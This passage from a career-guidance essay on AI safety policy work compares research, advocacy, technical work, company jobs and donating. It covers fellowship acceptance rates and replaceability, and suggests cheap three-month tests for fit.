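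Technical knowledge can change minds too. *Techies Wanted*, a guide to policy work for people with science and engineering backgrounds, describes an influential policymaker who hadn't known how little computing power it takes to modify a finished AI model. Learning this reportedly persuaded the policymaker to support restrictions on releasing some models openly. This is only an anecdote, but a short conversation with someone who understood the technology apparently influenced the policymaker more than the available papers had.

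Advocacy can also do harm. According to 80,000 Hours, one badly run meeting may make it harder for other groups to get meetings. Green-Lowe thinks people can avoid this by staying calm, listening and being polite, and that about four hours of training will stop most well-meaning people from sounding partisan. Good manners and training may be enough to prevent a rude meeting, but they would not have prevented the White House's attack on effective altruism in September 2026.

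Dickens takes seriously the danger that advocacy will backfire, but thinks people exaggerate it. His earlier research found that peaceful protests increased public support for their causes, so he expects milder forms of advocacy to be safe too, though he admits he has no direct evidence for this. The inference is doubtful because protests are aimed at the public, while a clumsy lobbyist can lose the trust of one staffer whose help is needed to pass a bill. Dickens also says some people he respects believe advocacy backfires by default, and that he doesn't understand why.

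ControlAI's record in Britain supports Green-Lowe on access to lawmakers, since its small staff met many of them despite starting without contacts. But the campaign has not yet led to a binding law, so it is weaker evidence that more advocates would lead to more laws.

### A pipeline built for researchers

Most of the training for newcomers leads to research, so they don't choose between research and advocacy on equal terms. Critics on the Effective Altruism Forum complained in 2025 that only about three of the more than 20 full-time AI safety fellowships were for people who didn't want to be researchers. As a result, someone who is better than 94% of applicants at research may fail to get a fellowship, even if they would be better than 99% of them at government work. People who get in are then more likely to be hired for management or advocacy, because employers see the fellowship as a sign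 of commitment.

Some experienced managers replied that the bias is partly reasonable. They had taught technical people to manage, but could not teach a manager enough technical knowledge to set priorities. This is a good argument for a research organisation but a poor one for an advocacy group that needs someone who knows how a Senate committee works.

Experienced people are also in short supply. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of the published evidence on hiring, finds signs that policy employers most want experienced political operators and people who combine technical and policy knowledge. Such people can find the field hard to enter. A participant in the discussion of *New talent is coming to AI safety* had heard from several people that they seemed "too rigid and rule-bound" for the field.

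### Getting a place

*Talent Constraints* lists roughly 15 to 20 governance and policy fellowships and gives a guess of several hundred graduates a year. Technical research programmes expect 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026, and many of them accept fewer than 3% of applicants. According to *the bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now*, MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025, when it accepted about 7% of those who completed every stage of the application.

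Governance fellowships are smaller. GovAI's three-month, full-time Washington fellowship took 13 people in autumn 2025 and 17 in summer 2026. GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2026, Research Track* invites both beginners and people with established careers in related fields. Fellows on that track choose their own project and attend seminars with experts. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* includes a grid that puts Horizon and TechCongress, which place people in government offices, among the most competitive policy programmes. Its author filled in the grid with help from an AI model and calls it "somewhat vibes based".

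An application can be worth making even when the acceptance rate is low. If it takes 10 hours and has a 3.5% chance of success, it is worth making when a place is worth more than about 286 hours, or roughly seven working weeks, of whatever the person would otherwise have done. For many people, a fellowship that starts a new career is easily worth that much. But as one reader points out in *Should I apply to a 3-5% acceptance rate fellowship*, some people already make as many applications as they have energy for, so they should compare each one with another application rather than with free time.

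A rejection is also weak evidence about ability. Someone with an independent 3.5% chance of success each time would need to apply about 20 times to have a 50% chance of getting at least one place. *Talent Constraints* adds that even the best ways of assessing candidates predict job performance only moderately well, and that reviewers with thousands of applications can't spend long on each.

Surprisingly, at least a few governance programmes accepted fewer people than they had room for, which matters for replaceability. If a programme leaves places empty because nobody else meets its standard, someone who does meet it isn't taking a place from a runner-up.

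About 80% of MATS alumni from before 2025 went on to work in AI safety, and about 10% founded an organisation. *Talent Constraints* cites a similar estimate for a group of technical and governance programmes, but warns that it may be unreliable. The estimate also doesn't measure how much difference the programmes made. If 60% of the people they narrowly rejected also found work in the field, a fellowship would have changed the careers of only about one in five graduates.

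### Where the graduates can go

GovAI plans to expand its US policy research team from five people to dozens over the coming years. If it added 30 researchers and nothing else changed, Green-Lowe's ratio would rise from 3.6 to about 4.2. But GovAI also runs a part-time course for people already working in Congress, the executive branch and think tanks. A fourth group will finish it this month. Staffers who take the course can use the research without waiting for an advocate to bring it to them.

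The expansion gives job-seekers more openings in research, even if advocacy is more neglected. Green-Lowe found only about 258 jobs in the two fields combined. If a tenth of them fell vacant each year, there would be about 26 openings for several hundred fellowship graduates. The count is from 2025 and covers only the United States, while the fellowships draw people from many countries, so the real competition may be less severe. Still, neither job can be the default for every fellowship graduate, and many will have to work in government, at companies or on other subjects.

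Government is often the better first step. 80,000 Hours says that moving from government into advocacy is typically easier than the reverse, and that experience as a staffer is the most valuable preparation for advocacy. It suggests that people without the right background spend a year in legislative work, communications or advocacy on another subject. It recommends advocacy itself only to people especially well suited to it.

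A reasonable default for a newcomer to policy is therefore to spend a year or two in a job close to decisions, such as a legislative staff post, before choosing between research and advocacy. People with political experience can go straight into advocacy. Researchers can stay in their jobs, but they should spend more of their time drafting and getting the drafts read.

### How policy compares with other careers

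| Career | Who tends to fit | Replaceability | How easy it is to change course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy research | Clear writers willing to recommend something specific | High for general papers, lower for rare technical or legal knowledge | Fairly easy to move into government |
| Advocacy | Sociable, pragmatic people who can stand losing | Low for experienced political staff, higher for beginners | Harder to move into government, especially after a public fight |
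| Technical safety research | People with strong technical skills who enjoy slow problems | High for juniors, low for people who can supervise them | Fairly easy to move into technical policy work |
| Work at an AI company | Skilled engineers, researchers and policy staff who can disagree with an employer | High for common engineering jobs, lower for rare security skills | Valuable experience, but some officials distrust it |
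| Donating | People with high earnings elsewhere | Low if good groups lack money, high if other donors would pay | Very easy, since the donor can change recipients every year |

Technical research is the strongest alternative to policy work for people who are good at it. *Talent Constraints* reports a shortage of senior researchers who can work independently and guide juniors, so a talented scientist may do more good by staying in research. But shyness may be a bad reason to rule out policy work. *Techies Wanted* argues that most policy roles for technical people don't require unusual social skills or a long political background. Designing a test for dangerous AI abilities, for instance, mostly takes programming and good experimental design.

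People who work at an AI company learn how the most advanced models work and may influence a decision before any regulator hears of it. 80,000 Hours cites the more than 3,000 Google employees whose 2018 letter halted the company's use of AI for military targeting. It adds that Google has recently agreed to let the government use its models for all lawful purposes, so the victory did not last. An employee may also help the company build the technology faster, a drawback that policy research doesn't have.

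Donating can be the best choice when someone else would do the job almost as well. Suppose an advocate costs $150,000 a year, and Maya could either take the job or earn more elsewhere and donate $50,000 a year. If the runner-up would be 90% as good as she is, taking the job adds a tenth of an advocate, while her donation pays for a third of one. If the group can't find anyone else suitable, taking the job adds a whole advocate, and her donation may go unspent.

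Advocacy groups seem to face shortages of both money and good candidates. Green-Lowe said in 2025 that groups were skipping important meetings because they couldn't afford enough staff, while 80,000 Hours has heard that some struggle to find good candidates. Green-Lowe's explanation, which fits both accounts, is that experienced political staff often have families and mortgages, so they won't join a group with only a year's funding. A donor who can promise money for several years may therefore do more for advocacy than one who gives the same total a year at a time. Small donors, though, have to judge the groups with little evidence about which ones change laws.

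### What to try in three months

People can test most of these options without leaving their jobs. The tests below take little time, and the hours listed are rough estimates. Each person should write down what would count as failure before starting.

| Test | Time | Reason to continue | Reason to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a two-page draft of one undrafted policy, naming who must do what | 20 hours | Someone who has worked on bills argues about the wording or asks for another version | After two rewrites, it still doesn't say who must act |
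| Hold ten conversations with local legislative staff, advocates and critics of AI regulation | 30 hours | At least one person asks for more information, and the next meeting is something to look forward to | Nobody follows up, and every meeting is a misery |
| Volunteer for an advocacy group or election campaign | 4 hours a week for 8 weeks | The organiser offers more responsible work | Adapting the message to different audiences feels like lying |
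| Reproduce a published test of an AI model and explain it to a non-expert | 30 hours | The result is correct and the listener can explain why it matters | The technical work is enjoyable but the explaining isn't, which favours technical research |

80,000 Hours also suggests spending a few days in a policy centre such as Washington, London or a state capital and inviting people there to coffee. This is a quick way to find out whether the daily work sounds bearable.

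The conversations are probably the most informative test for a would-be advocate. Suppose Maya thinks there is a 30% chance that she would be good at advocacy. She guesses that 80% of good advocates would get at least one serious follow-up from ten conversations, compared with 30% of poor ones. Her estimate should rise to about 53% if she gets at least one and fall to about 11% if she gets none. If she gets none, she should try something else unless she can find a specific fault to correct, such as having approached the wrong offices.

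Green-Lowe proposes a harsher test for people already employed as policy researchers, who should ask themselves which officials they have talked to this month and what any of those officials will do differently as a result. One month without a good answer proves little, because officials may have been busy with an election. But a researcher who has spent three months trying to get finished work to the right people, and still can't name anyone who wants it, should change the topic or the format, and probably the job if that fails too.

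A volunteer should end the test early if a staffer or an experienced advocate says that a meeting has made it harder for other groups to get a hearing, or if the volunteer is tempted to hide who sent them. They should hold no more meetings until somebody competent has sat in on a rehearsal. People who do badly in meetings but enjoy drafting have reason to give up advocacy but stay in policy. Those who dislike both can keep their present job and help fund someone better suited to the work.
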